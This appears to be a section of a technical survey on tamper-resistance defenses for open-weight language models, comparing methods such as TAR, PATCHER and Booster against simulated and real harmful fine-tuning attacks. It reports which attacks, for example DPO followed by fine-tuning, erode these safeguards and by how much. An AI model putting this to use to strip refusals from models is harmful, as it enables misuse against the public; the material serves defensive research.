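The limiting case is a defense that involves no attack run and no attacker network. The defender picks a set $\Delta$ of allowed disturbances and trains the model to behave well under the worst of them. Zloczower and colleagues write this family of defenses, in slightly different notation, as

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,L_{\mathrm{align}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta),$$

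where $L_{\mathrm{align}}$ is low for a model that is both safe and useful. The disturbance $\delta$ can apply to the activations, as in Vaccine, or to the weights, as in sharpness-aware unlearning, which trains a model to lack hazardous knowledge even after a small change to its weights. Finding the worst $\delta$ exactly is too hard, so sharpness-aware methods usually take one step of fixed length in the direction that raises the loss fastest. In place of an attacker's data, optimizer and schedule, the defender has little more than a size to choose.

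AntiDote falls between this family and simulated fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues list it with the bounded disturbances in their table of defenses and with the simulated attacks in their text.

The coverage argument that failed earlier would work for changes to the weights. If a model kept its safeguard under every weight change up to a certain length, it wouldn't matter whether such a change came from full-parameter fine-tuning, LoRA or a hypernetwork. In practice, the defender checks only an approximate worst case, and a real attack can leave the protected region. By the earlier estimate, the first Adam step on a model with eight billion weights can cover a distance of 1.8 at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, so a region with that radius might cover little more than one step.

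The experiments mostly fit this picture. In Wang and colleagues' test, training a model to be insensitive to small weight changes worked well against a very small attack, a single pass through 60 examples. Zloczower and colleagues used far longer attacks, and models trained with each of the three disturbance-based defenses they tested became more harmful. The exception to the general failure was one of these three, VAA, which disturbs the weights and concentrates on the examples where the model currently does worst. It kept harmfulness low throughout the attack on Zephyr-7B, but not on the other three models.

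Attackers can also edit the weights directly, without fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) include such an edit when training their defense.

### Combining the kinds of weight change

None of these studies trained one defense against full-parameter attackers, LoRA attackers and a mixture while keeping everything else the same, so the best proportions are unknown. Including both kinds is still safer, since TAR and PATCHER both lost protection when the attacker switched to LoRA. Adding LoRA attackers requires few changes to the training procedure. The defender runs the LoRA attack, computes $(\alpha/r)BA$ for each matrix to get the attack vector, and then updates the original weights as before.

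The LoRA attackers need their own range of learning rates, just as each optimizer does. The rank is also worth varying. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, going from rank 32 to rank 128 raised the plainly trained model's ASR from 1.3% to 8.9%, although the size of that effect depends on how $\alpha$ changes with the rank. Drawing new random values for $A$ in every simulated attack starts each one in a different set of directions, which adds variety without extra compute.

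## How long and how strong the simulated attack should be

After choosing the attacker's data, optimizer and weights, the defender still has to decide how long each simulated attack should run. A longer attack is closer to what a real attacker would do, but it takes more computing power and gives the defender a less accurate gradient.

### From one step to 300

| Method | Steps in the simulated attack | What the defender wants from the attacked model |
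|---|---|---|
| Booster | 1 | Little progress toward harmful answers |
| CTRAP | 1 | Collapse on ordinary dialogue |
| MLAC | 16 | Poor accuracy on the blocked task |
| TAR | 64 | Uncertain predictions, or continued refusal |
| PATCHER | 300 | Safe answers |

TAR's and PATCHER's attackers differ less than their step counts suggest. TAR's attacker takes 64 steps with 64 examples each, or 4,096 examples in all, while PATCHER's takes 300 steps with four examples each, or 1,200 in all. By the ceilings worked out earlier, TAR's attacker can move a weight by up to 0.0026 at its higher learning rate, and PATCHER's by up to 0.003.

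Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, designed their one-step method for a milder threat than open weights. In their setting, a company fine-tunes its own model on data that customers upload, some of it harmful, so the customer controls the data but not the training procedure. Booster minimizes

$$f(\theta)+\lambda\left(h(\theta)-h\!\left(\theta-\rho\,\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\|\nabla h(\theta)\|}\right)\right),$$

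where $f$ is the loss on safe answers, $h$ is the loss on harmful answers, $\rho$ is the length of the simulated step, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The part in large brackets is the amount by which one harmful step would reduce the harmful loss. For a short step, it is roughly $\rho\,\|\nabla h(\theta)\|$, so Booster mostly makes the harmful loss flat around the released weights.

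The penalty does not directly affect the loss farther away. An attacker who uses Adam can also cross a flat region almost as fast as a steep one, as long as the gradient keeps pointing the same way.

The flat region may also be very small. When PATCHER's developers tuned Booster for their comparison, the best of the four step lengths they tried was 0.02. The first Adam step of their test attack can cover about 0.4 (10⁻⁵ × √(1.5 × 10⁹)), roughly 20 times as far. This may be why Booster gave no protection in that comparison, although Huang and colleagues found in their own tests that it reduced average harmful scores by up to 17% compared with Vaccine.

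CTRAP also simulates one harmful step, but for a different purpose. As Zloczower and colleagues describe it, the defender trains the model that results from the step to answer general dialogue with a fixed error token. The defender hopes that a real attacker who follows the same direction will end up with a broken model. CTRAP therefore relies on the first step being a good predictor of the rest of the attack.

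### Longer attacks in MLAC and TAR

Two experiments that varied only the length of the simulated attack found that longer was better. The earlier one used MLAC (Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring), which Henderson and colleagues developed to stop a model from learning to recognise gender. They compared simulated attacks of 0, 4 and 16 steps on BERT-tiny, a model with a few million weights. The test attacker had between 20 and 200 examples, could train for up to 1,000 steps, and tried 50 configurations for each dataset.

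With 16 simulated steps, the attacked model did hardly better than one that started from random weights. A similar method with no simulated steps had no visible effect on the attacker's final accuracy. Sixteen steps were enough against attacks up to 60 times as long, though only for a tiny model, one yes-or-no task and an attacker with very little data.

Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. They then fine-tuned each version for 1,000 steps on hazardous biology text not used in that training. In each case, the attacker's loss stayed high for a while and then fell. With longer simulated attacks, the loss stayed at a higher level and fell later.

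The direction of this result is probably right, but its size is uncertain. Tamirisa and colleagues report the attacker's loss rather than accuracy on hazardous questions, and they mention no repeated runs. In their separate test with five data orders, results varied a lot after about 500 steps, so the point at which each plateau ends may be partly due to chance. If they kept computing the tamper-resistance loss at every fourth step, the 8-step version averaged the loss over only two points per update and the 64-step version over 16, so some of the improvement could come from less noisy updates.

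Another of their tests shows that resistance can last well beyond the simulated length. During an attack at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the 64-step model's predictions stayed close to maximum uncertainty for about 200 steps, three times as long as any attack in training. Over 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, a level at which the model typically gives the correct next word fragment a probability of about one in 1,100.

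A long simulated attack helps little if the defender's loss protects only against its first few steps, as happened when Tamirisa and colleagues adapted MLAC to Llama-3-8B. After attack, the adapted version averaged 50.6% on the biosecurity questions, compared with 35.2% for TAR, and it had less general knowledge before attack.

### PATCHER's 300-step attacks

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* centers its method, PATCHER, on longer simulated attacks. PATCHER repeats the following round 15 times.

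1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 300 steps on harmful requests with unsafe answers.
2. Subtract the current weights from the attacked ones to get the attack vector $\delta$.
3. Go back to the current weights and train them for 1,000 steps on harmful requests with safe answers, keeping $\delta$ fixed.
4. Start the next round from the resulting weights, with a new attack.

In the third step, the defender minimizes

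$$\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{safe}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{safe}}$ is the error in predicting safe answers and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Half of the loss therefore trains the model to answer safely with the attack vector added, and the other half trains it to answer safely as released. Using one vector for 1,000 updates is what makes 300-step attacks affordable.

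The table compares PATCHER's main result, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with results for two larger models. The attack is the usual one, 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. The figures are ASR in percent, with the results for plain safety training in brackets.

| Model | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2 (56.0) | 18.1 (38.8) | 26.5 (58.6) |
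| Qwen3-4B | 33.1 (56.2) | 20.4 (39.7) | 31.0 (67.2) |
| Llama-3-8B | 56.4 (90.7) | 26.0 (48.3) | 55.5 (91.3) |

PATCHER did better than plain safety training in all nine comparisons, but its advantage was smaller on larger models. It cut the average ASR by 59% on the smallest model, 48% on the middle one and 40% on the largest. The models come from different families, so size may not be the cause. Still, the attack length of 300 steps came from experiments on the smallest model, and it may not be right for a model several times larger.

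The best evidence on length comes from experiments that varied the number of simulated steps in PATCHER. With 50 simulated steps, the method gave little protection on AdvBench. Protection improved quickly between 50 and 300 steps and then levelled off. A parallel version that simulated 500 steps did no better on AdvBench (19.0%), although it also used attack vectors from older copies of the model.

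The comparison between PATCHER and TAR in the same test is weaker evidence about length. TAR simulates 64 steps, yet its ASR on AdvBench was 91.2%, far worse than plain safety training. But PATCHER's developers gave TAR's tamper-resistance loss a weight of 4, while Tamirisa and colleagues had used 0.1 for refusal. On Llama-3-8B, PATCHER's developers tested the TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released, and its average ASR was 73.9%, slightly below the 76.8% for plain safety training.

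PATCHER's developers also varied the length of the test attack. Averaged over the lengths they tried, simulating attacks during training reduced the attack success rate by 41% to 51%, depending on the benchmark, and the gap did not close as the test attacks got longer. In these tests, the attacker kept training on the same small dataset. Long attacks with larger harmful datasets have weakened every other defense that researchers have tested this way.

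### A bound on the gradient error

The PATCHER paper justifies longer attacks with a mathematical result, Proposition 1, about the gap between the gradient a defender uses and the exact gradient.

Let $z_t(\theta)$ be the weights after $t$ attack steps that start from $\theta$. The real attacker takes $T_{\mathrm{test}}$ steps, so the defender wants to lower $L_+(z_{T_{\mathrm{test}}}(\theta))$, where $L_+$ is the loss on safe answers. The correct gradient, $g$, is the gradient of this loss with respect to $\theta$. The defender instead uses $\hat g$, the gradient of $L_+$ at the weights reached after only $T_{\mathrm{train}}$ simulated steps. The relative error is $\sigma=\|\hat g-g\|/\|g\|$. If $\sigma$ is below 1, a small enough update with $\hat g$ will lower the loss after the real attack.

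Proposition 1 gives the bound

$$\sigma\le\eta\big(M_-T_{\mathrm{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\mathrm{test}}-T_{\mathrm{train}})\big)+O(\eta^2).$$

The other symbols are:

- $\eta$, the learning rate, which is the same for the real and simulated attackers.
- $M_-$ and $M_+$, the fastest rates at which the gradients of the attacker's loss and the defender's loss can change as the weights move.
- $G$, the largest ratio between the lengths of the attacker's and defender's gradients during the steps that the simulation leaves out.
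- $O(\eta^2)$, a remainder that becomes negligible when $\eta$ is small enough.

The proof assumes plain gradient descent, a simulated attack no longer than the real one, and the same attack data in both.

The term $\eta M_-T_{\mathrm{test}}$ comes from treating the attack vector as a constant, even though changing the original weights also changes that vector. Each attack step can alter the effect of that change by a fraction of up to $\eta M_-$, and the errors add up over the whole attack. The mismatch term, $\eta M_+G(T_{\mathrm{test}}-T_{\mathrm{train}})$, comes from stopping the simulation early. Each missing step would move the weights farther, which can change the defender's gradient by a fraction of up to $\eta M_+G$.

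Only the bound's mismatch term depends on the length of the simulated attack, and it changes too slowly to explain PATCHER's results. With 2,000 test steps, going from 50 to 300 simulated steps reduces the missing steps by 13%, from 1,950 to 1,700. If $M_-$ and $M_+G$ are equal, the whole bound falls by only 6%. The bound also falls linearly, so going from 300 to 550 steps should help as much as going from 50 to 300, but PATCHER's measured gains had already slowed by then.

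The proof also contains an exact bound without the remainder:

$$\sigma\le(1-\eta M_-)^{-T_{\mathrm{test}}}\,(1-\eta M_+G)^{-(T_{\mathrm{test}}-T_{\mathrm{train}})}-1.$$

Here the error compounds over the steps left out of the simulation, so longer simulations could in principle reduce it much faster. But if the bound is below 1 at 300 simulated steps, increasing from 50 to 300 steps cannot have reduced the bound by more than 18%. A much larger reduction is possible only if the bound at 300 steps is still too high to guarantee anything.

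Even when the simulated attack is as long as the real one, the error from the constant attack vector remains. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 2,000 steps, that term is $0.02M_-$, so the guarantee fails if $M_-$ is above 50. The PATCHER paper reports no estimate of $M_-$, and its experiments use AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. Proposition 1 is a reasonable argument that longer simulations should help somewhat, but a defender can't use it to choose the number of steps.

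### Why the gains level off

PATCHER suggests that the gains level off because the simulated and test attackers use different data. In this explanation, the two attacks change the model's weights in increasingly different ways as they run longer, so extra simulated steps produce weights that the test attack never reaches. This is plausible, since the simulated attacker trains only on harmful examples, while 80% of the test attacker's data is mathematics. A defender could check the explanation by using the same data mixture in both attacks and seeing whether the gains continue past 300 steps.

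Counting harmful examples instead of steps suggests another explanation, which would also account for the fast improvement before 300 steps. The 2,000-step test uses 8,000 examples, about 1,600 of them harmful, which is as many as 400 steps on harmful data alone would use. By this count, lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps reduces the gap between it and the test from 350 steps to 100, or by 71%, and lengthening it beyond 400 would add little.

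This count ignores the mathematics steps, which also change the weights, and the test attacker repeats 200 harmful examples while the simulated one trains on new ones. But the count is consistent with PATCHER's finding that the method's benefit was clearest when at most half of the attack data was harmful. If the count is right, the best length for a simulated attack depends on how much harmful data the defender expects a real attacker to use, and 300 steps would be too few against a long attack that uses only harmful data.

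A 50-step attack may also fail because it does too little damage. If the model still refuses most requests after the attack, the tamper-resistance loss is already low, and minimizing it is much like plain safety training. A defender can check for this by measuring ASR at several points during an attack on a model with an ordinary safeguard. The simulated attack should run for at least as many steps as it takes for that safeguard to clearly fail.

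### Stronger attacks of the same length

In MLAC, Henderson and colleagues adjust the simulated attacker's learning rate and the starting weights of its final layer throughout training, so that 16 steps do as much damage as possible. They also correct the attacked model's predictions with a simple linear adjustment. Without it, a model could appear to fail at recognising gender by giving the opposite answer every time, which an attacker could easily reverse. The correction improved the defense slightly.

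TAR and PATCHER use fixed learning rates instead. A learned rate would spare the defender a manual search, but it could narrow training to one kind of attack. The experiments with MLAC don't show how much the learned rate contributed.

The attacker's loss can matter as much as the number of steps. PATCHER tests an attack that spends its first 1,000 steps on direct preference optimization (DPO) and its last 1,000 on ordinary fine-tuning. DPO trains on pairs of answers, here making the harmful answer more likely and the model's own refusal less likely. The setting $\beta$ limits how far the model can drift from its starting point. The table compares this attack with 2,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning and with attacks whose first 200 or 500 steps train the model to make refusals less likely. The figures are ASR in percent, averaged over the three benchmarks.

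| Attack | PATCHER | Plain safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.9 | 51.1 |
| DPO with β = 0.1, then ordinary fine-tuning | 44.6 | 46.8 |
| DPO with β = 0.5, then ordinary fine-tuning | 42.1 | 40.7 |
| 200 steps against refusals, then ordinary fine-tuning | 28.1 | 21.3 |
| 500 steps against refusals, then ordinary fine-tuning | 29.9 | 36.5 |

All four alternatives were weaker than ordinary fine-tuning against the plainly trained model but stronger against PATCHER. DPO removed nearly all of PATCHER's advantage. A defender who ranked attacks by how well they break an ordinary safeguard would have put DPO below ordinary fine-tuning and might have left it out.

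PATCHER reports that the model's probability of giving safe answers fell sharply after 500 steps of DPO. It concludes that DPO moves the weights in different directions from ordinary fine-tuning, and suggests combining several losses in the simulated attacks. Adding some DPO attacks is therefore probably a better use of extra steps than extending ordinary attacks beyond 300.

### Making attacks stronger during training

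The defender could also use a curriculum that starts with weak attacks and strengthens them during training, for example by lengthening them from 16 steps to 300 or gradually raising their learning rate.

TAR instead mixes attack lengths in every update, because it computes the tamper-resistance loss at many points along each attack. The mixture stays the same throughout training. MLAC similarly averages the defender's loss over the steps of each attack.

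Attacks also adapt without any schedule, since each one starts from the current defended weights. If the defender has just removed a weakness, the next attack has to make progress some other way. Even so, PATCHER's later attacks did less damage than its early ones. The attacker's own loss also stayed higher than on a plainly trained model, although PATCHER doesn't train for this directly. Attacks of a fixed length therefore gave the defender less and less to correct.

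There is good reason to lengthen attacks as the model improves. Starting with short attacks could save compute, because a few dozen steps may be enough to break the safeguard early in training, and the rest of a long attack adds little. Short attacks also give more accurate gradients, because the error from treating the attack vector as a constant grows with the number of steps.

If simulated attacks start short and lengthen during training, the model may first learn a defense that works only against short attacks. Later training on long attacks alone could also weaken resistance to short ones. The defender also has to choose the starting length, the final length and how fast the length increases, and testing each choice requires a full training run.

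Neither Tamirisa and colleagues nor PATCHER compared a rising schedule with a fixed length, so these arguments remain untested. PATCHER's setup would be convenient for testing them. Fifteen attacks that rise evenly from 50 to 550 steps could be compared with 15 attacks of 300 steps, since both schedules take 4,500 steps in total. Running the same 15 rising lengths in random order would show whether any improvement came from the order or just from the variety of lengths.

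Without such a comparison, a mixture of lengths is the safer choice, because it keeps short attacks in training until the end and the defender has no schedule to tune. If the longest attacks stop doing much damage partway through training, the defender can add longer ones to the mixture.

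## What stronger and more varied attackers cost

Longer attacks, extra losses and a wider range of learning rates all seem to help, but a defender can't just add everything. Some additions take more computing power. Others don't, but they leave fewer rounds of training against each attacker. Pushing harder for resistance can also damage the model's general ability.

### Counting attack steps

The total number of simulated attack steps is

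$$C=\frac{U\,n\,T}{k},$$

where $U$ is the number of defender updates, $n$ the number of attackers per update, $T$ the attack length, and $k$ the number of updates that share one attack. Doubling $n$ or $T$ doubles the total, and doubling $k$ halves it.

| Method | Updates | Attackers per update | Attack length | Updates per attack | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, biosecurity | 750 | 1 | 64 | 1 | 48,000 |
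| Booster, as PATCHER's developers ran it | 15,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15,000 |
| PATCHER | 15,000 | 1 | 300 | 1,000 | 4,500 |
| PATCHER with a new attack for every update | 15,000 | 1 | 300 | 1 | 4,500,000 |

TAR counts as one attacker per update because Tamirisa and colleagues take all the attacked weights for an update from a single run.

The formula is better for comparing versions of one method than for comparing different methods, because the compute per step varies between methods. TAR's attackers process 64 examples per step, or 3.1 million over all of training. PATCHER's attackers use a smaller model and process four examples per step, or 18,000 in total.

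The defender's own gradients also take compute. At 16 points per attack, a TAR update needs 17 defender gradients, or 12,750 over 750 updates, compared with 48,000 attack steps. PATCHER's defender computes two gradients per update, one with the attack vector added and one without, for a total of 30,000, compared with 4,500 attack steps. Doubling the attack length would increase the total number of gradients by about 79% for TAR and 13% for PATCHER.

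Testing can take almost as much compute as training. The biosecurity tests of TAR ran 26 attackers three times each, with 500 steps per run, for a total of 39,000 attack steps.

### Measured time and memory

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports how long each defense took to train and how much graphics processor (GPU) memory it used in total.

| Method | Hours | Memory (GB) |
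|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 1.00 | 35.0 |
| Vaccine | 1.33 | 35.5 |
| PATCHER, parallel version | 1.55 | 91.0 |
| PATCHER | 2.25 | 44.1 |
| TAR | 2.50 | 70.6 |
| Booster | 3.32 | 54.3 |

Booster takes the longest even though it simulates the shortest attack, because it runs a new attack for every update. Each of its 15,000 updates needs three gradients, compared with one in plain training. PATCHER simulates attacks 300 times as long but finishes an hour sooner because it reuses them across updates. If it ran a new attack for every update, it would need 4.5 million attack steps, which would take about 300 hours at the speed of plain training.

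The parallel version of PATCHER runs the attacks on separate GPUs while the defender trains. This saves 0.70 hours, which is a rough estimate of the time the attacks add to the ordinary version. The 4,500 attack steps should take only 0.30 hours at the speed of plain training, so copying weights and switching between stages probably account for much of the rest. With one GPU for each side, the parallel version would use more compute than the ordinary one, 3.1 GPU-hours instead of 2.25.

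The TAR figure is for a much smaller job than the biosecurity training. In the PATCHER paper, TAR's refusal version ran for 250 updates, with four examples per attack step. The paper reports sampling three attackers, which could mean three per update. That would require 48,000 attack steps, which would take 3.2 hours at the speed of plain training, but the whole run took 2.50 hours. If all the methods used the same hardware, TAR must have run one attacker per update here too.

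Memory can limit the choice of attackers before time does. A simulated attack with AdamW needs its own two running averages per weight, in addition to those of the defender's optimizer. At four bytes each, the attack's averages take 64 GB for a model with eight billion weights. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight GPUs with 80 GB each and still had to move the defender's optimizer into ordinary computer memory during each attack. PATCHER's developers ran out of memory when they tried to repeat TAR's training on a model of this size. PATCHER itself needs 9 GB more than plain training, mainly to store the attack vector.

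### Using one attack for many updates

PATCHER makes 1,000 updates against one attack vector. By the end, the defended weights have changed, so a new attack from them would produce a somewhat different vector. Proposition 2 of the PATCHER paper bounds the error this causes in the defender's gradient.

As before, $\sigma$ is the relative error, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how fast the gradients of the attacker's and defender's losses can change. If the simulated attack is as long as the real one, at $T$ steps, then after $k$ updates with the same vector

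$$\sigma\le B_\eta+\eta^2M_-M_+Tk+O(\eta^3),\qquad B_\eta=(1-\eta M_-)^{-T}-1.$$

The first part, $B_\eta$, is roughly $\eta M_-T$, the error from the constant attack vector in Proposition 1. The second part is the price of reuse. It comes from multiplying three effects:

1. After $k$ updates, the defended weights have moved by about $\eta k$ times the length of the defender's gradient.
2. A new attack from there would give a vector that differs from the old one by up to about $\eta M_-T$ times that distance.
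3. This difference in the weights can change the defender's gradient by up to $M_+$ times as much.

The PATCHER paper concludes that reuse has a limited effect because $\eta^2$ is tiny, but $k$ is large. The reuse term is about $\eta M_+k$ times as large as $B_\eta$. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 updates, this ratio is about $0.01M_+$, so reuse would be the larger source of error if $M_+$ is above 100. The paper gives no estimate of $M_+$.

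The analysis of the first effect also assumes plain gradient descent, but PATCHER's defender uses AdamW. If the gradient has length 1, AdamW can move a model with 1.5 billion weights up to about 39,000 times as far per step as plain gradient descent. The proposition explains why a short period of reuse might be harmless, but only experiments can show how short it has to be.

PATCHER's developers tried three values. The first three columns of results give the attack success rate (ASR) in percent on each benchmark, and the last column is calculated assuming 15,000 updates in total.

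| Updates per attack | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI | Average | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.8 | 13.9 | 16.6 | 13.1 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 14.1 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 | 20.9 | 4,500 |

Attacking every 500 updates instead of every 1,000 cuts the average ASR by a third. Based on the timings above, the 15 extra attacks would add between 0.3 and 0.7 hours to a 2.25-hour run. Attacking every 200 updates adds another 45 attacks and lowers the average by only one more point, which could easily be noise. PATCHER's main results all use attacks every 1,000 updates, so they probably understate what the method can do.

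The developers do not report whether they kept the total at 15,000 updates. If they instead kept the number of attacks at 15, the version with 200 updates per attack did best with only a fifth of the defensive training, which would be stronger evidence against reusing each attack for many updates.

The improvement may come from more varied attacks rather than fresher vectors. With the total number of updates fixed, using each vector for 500 updates instead of 1,000 also exposes the model to 30 different attack runs instead of 15. To separate the two effects, a defender could compute two vectors at the start of each 1,000-update round and alternate between them. This takes the same number of attack steps as computing a new vector every 500 updates and gives the same variety, but the vectors get as old as in the original method. If variety matters more, storing several vectors would be an easy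 way to get it, especially for low-rank attacks, whose vectors take up very little memory.

The parallel version uses even older attacks. The attacker starts from a saved copy of the defended weights, and the defender keeps training while the attack runs. When the attack finishes, the defender subtracts its current weights from the attacked copy, so the resulting vector also reverses whatever the defender has learned in the meantime. After the usual attack, this version did about as well as the ordinary one on AdvBench, but its ASR on BeaverTails was 26.1%, compared with 18.1% for the ordinary version. The developers describe the loss as marginal, which is fair for most of their comparisons but not for BeaverTails.

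### More kinds of attacker for the same compute

The cost formula doesn't include the number of different attackers in the training attack distribution. A defender who spreads TAR's 750 runs over 60 attackers instead of 6 uses the same number of attack steps, apart from small differences such as the extra work for a LoRA attack. But each attacker gets about 12 runs instead of 125.

PATCHER has far less room for variety because it runs only 15 attacks. If each attack were drawn at random from six equally likely kinds, each kind would appear 2.5 times on average, and there is a 36% chance that at least one would never appear. The defender can avoid missing any by going through all six in a random order, then reshuffling and repeating.

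Variety also makes the updates noisier. If $g$ is the tamper-resistance gradient averaged over $n$ independently drawn attackers and $\bar g$ is its average over the whole distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g-\bar g\|^2=\frac{V_{\mathrm{within}}+V_{\mathrm{between}}}{n}.$$

$V_{\mathrm{within}}$ measures how much the gradient varies between runs of the same attacker, for example with different data orders. $V_{\mathrm{between}}$ measures how much the average gradient varies between attackers. Adding a near-duplicate attacker hardly changes the noise but teaches the model little, while adding a very different one usually increases the noise. The defender can reduce the noise by averaging gradients from several attackers before each update, but with a fixed number of attack steps, averaging over six attackers leaves a sixth as many updates.

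Researchers have studied this choice for image classifiers, where the attacker alters the picture, not the weights. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that run every attack on each training example and use the average or the worst loss, as well as stochastic adversarial training, which picks one attack at random. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods using 21 attacks, including simulated fog, blur and small changes to individual pixels. The table gives average percent accuracy on attacked images for three datasets, so higher is better.

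| Attacks used at each step | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, drawn at random | 51.4 | 27.5 | 55.9 | 2,387 |
| One, in a fixed order | 51.2 | 27.1 | 53.0 | 2,375 |
| All 21, with gradients averaged | 51.5 | 27.4 | 56.3 | 47,241 |
| All 21, with conflicts between gradients reduced | 52.1 | 28.1 | 57.6 | 47,824 |
| One, chosen by recent results | 51.8 | 28.0 | 57.8 | 2,408 |

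Running all 21 attacks at every step took 20 times as long as drawing one at random and was hardly better. The fixed order did worst on all three datasets, though the difference was clear only on SVHN. This is a reason to reshuffle the attackers each time.

The last row is CAS, the paper's method. It favors attacks whose loss has recently fallen quickly and whose use in training seems to have helped against the other attacks, but it still tries attacks it has rarely used. It matched or nearly matched the best of the slower methods in a twentieth of the time.

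Wang, Wei and colleagues also started with three pixel-level attacks and added the other 18 in groups of three. Average accuracy over all 21 attacks rose steadily, while accuracy against the original three fell slightly. Some fall is unsurprising, because the original three start with all of the sampling weight and end with half.

These results support using one varied attacker per update rather than many at once, but they may not carry over to language models. Each classifier made ten passes through its training images, with an attack drawn at random at every step, so even a rarely chosen attack could appear many times. PATCHER uses 15 attacks in total, which gives random draws much less chance to even out.

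No published experiment on language models appears to have varied the number of simulated fine-tuning attackers at fixed compute. The closest is TAR's comparison of training with and without the harmless-first attackers. If both versions had 750 updates, going from four attackers to six cut the runs per attacker from about 188 to 125, and the model still became more resistant overall. But Tamirisa and colleagues chose the added attackers to fix a known weakness, so the result is weak evidence about variety in general. A direct test would divide the same 750 runs among two, six and 24 attackers and try each finished model against attackers not used to train any of them.

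### When attackers conflict

Training against one attacker can make the model weaker against another. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the defender's tamper-resistance loss for two attackers, a small update of $-\eta g_1$ changes the second loss by about $-\eta\,g_1\cdot g_2$. The update helps against both attackers if the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees, but makes the model weaker against the second attacker if the angle is larger.

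The DPO attacks that removed most of PATCHER's advantage might conflict with ordinary fine-tuning attacks in this way, because the PATCHER paper infers that the two kinds of attack move the weights in diverging directions.

The evidence is indirect, because the developers measured how likely the model was to give safe answers and did not compare the attack vectors. Even if the attacks diverge, one change to the model might protect it against both, and adding DPO to the simulated attacks would then have little downside. A defender can check whether the defenses conflict by running each attacker once from the same weights and comparing the resulting gradients. For six 64-step attackers, this takes 384 attack steps, less than 1% of TAR's total.

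Training an image classifier against one attack often makes it more vulnerable to another, and the harm often runs in only one direction. Wang, Wei and colleagues took a classifier that already resisted one pixel-level attack, trained it further against one attack at a time, and measured how its accuracy changed against each of the others. Training against pixel-level attacks improved accuracy against most other kinds, such as fog, but training against those kinds usually reduced accuracy against pixel-level attacks. Summed over all the pairs, the changes were a net loss in accuracy.

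They also derive a limit, for two attacks in a simplified setting, on how far the weights can safely move while training against only one. If $R$ is the average loss over both attacks, $\psi$ is the angle between its gradient and that of the attack in use, and $h$ is the largest curvature of $R$, then moving a distance $d$ lowers $R$ as long as

$$d<\frac{2\,\|\nabla R\|\cos\psi}{h}.$$

Moving a distance $d$ lowers $R$ by about $\|\nabla R\|\,d\cos\psi$, while curvature can raise it by as much as $\tfrac12hd^2$. The limit is the distance at which these two changes cancel. It shrinks as the attacks become less alike and reaches zero when $\psi$ is 90 degrees.

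By this argument, conflict is a greater danger for PATCHER than for TAR, which can switch attackers after every update. PATCHER makes 1,000 updates in a row against one vector, so its last 1,000 updates all respond to the last attack. If a PATCHER-style defender adds DPO attackers, it would probably be safer to alternate between a DPO vector and one from ordinary fine-tuning within each round than to give each its own round.

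### Instability and lost general ability

PATCHER's interpolation factor $\alpha$, normally 0.5, is the share of the defender's loss that comes from the attacked weights. The attack success rate on AdvBench fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose from 0.1 to 1. But at 1, training became unstable, and the model sometimes gave incoherent answers even before any attack.

The reason is fairly clear from the loss. With $\alpha=1$, the defender adjusts $\theta$ so that $\theta+\delta$ gives safe answers, while $\delta$ stays fixed. This amounts to giving the attacked model ordinary safety training and then subtracting the attack vector. The defender releases the weights left after the subtraction, but the loss doesn't measure whether those weights still work. The developers' measurements fit this explanation. At $\alpha=0.5$, the model predicted safe answers about equally well with and without the attack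 vector, but at higher values it did much better with the vector.

A longer or stronger attack produces a larger $\delta$, so the released weights lie farther from the ones the defender is training. Defenders who strengthen their attackers may therefore need to lower $\alpha$, although PATCHER's developers tried different values of $\alpha$ only with 300-step attacks.

A badly chosen tamper-resistance loss can also make training fail. When Tamirisa and colleagues adapted MLAC to Llama-3-8B, training diverged until they capped the loss the defender was maximizing. Their adaptation of SOPHON, a similar method for image models, never produced a usable model despite heavy tuning. Even before any attack, the resulting models scored 23% to 27% on general knowledge, where random guessing scores 25%.

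TAR's training was stable, but it reduced the model's general knowledge. The table gives the model's retain accuracy (its accuracy on general-knowledge questions outside biosecurity before any attack) and its average accuracy on hazardous biology after attack, both as percentages.

| Version | Retain accuracy | Post-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3 | 70.5 |
| Random Mapping only | 59.7 | 61.6 |
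| Simulated attackers only | 62.5 | 35.5 |
| Both, tamper-resistance weight 1 | 62.5 | 39.9 |
| Both, tamper-resistance weight 4 | 54.7 | 35.2 |

The simulated attackers account for only part of the fall from 67.3% to 54.7%. They caused a drop of 4.8 points on their own, while Random Mapping alone caused one of 7.6.

Lowering the weight on the tamper-resistance loss from 4 to 1 restored most of the lost general knowledge. Counting only accuracy above random guessing, the model trained with weight 4 keeps 70% of its general knowledge and loses 78% of its hazardous knowledge after attack. With weight 1, it keeps 89% and loses 67%. A developer who wants people to use the model might well prefer the lower weight. Both settings use the same attackers and number of attack steps, so lowering the weight takes no extra compute.

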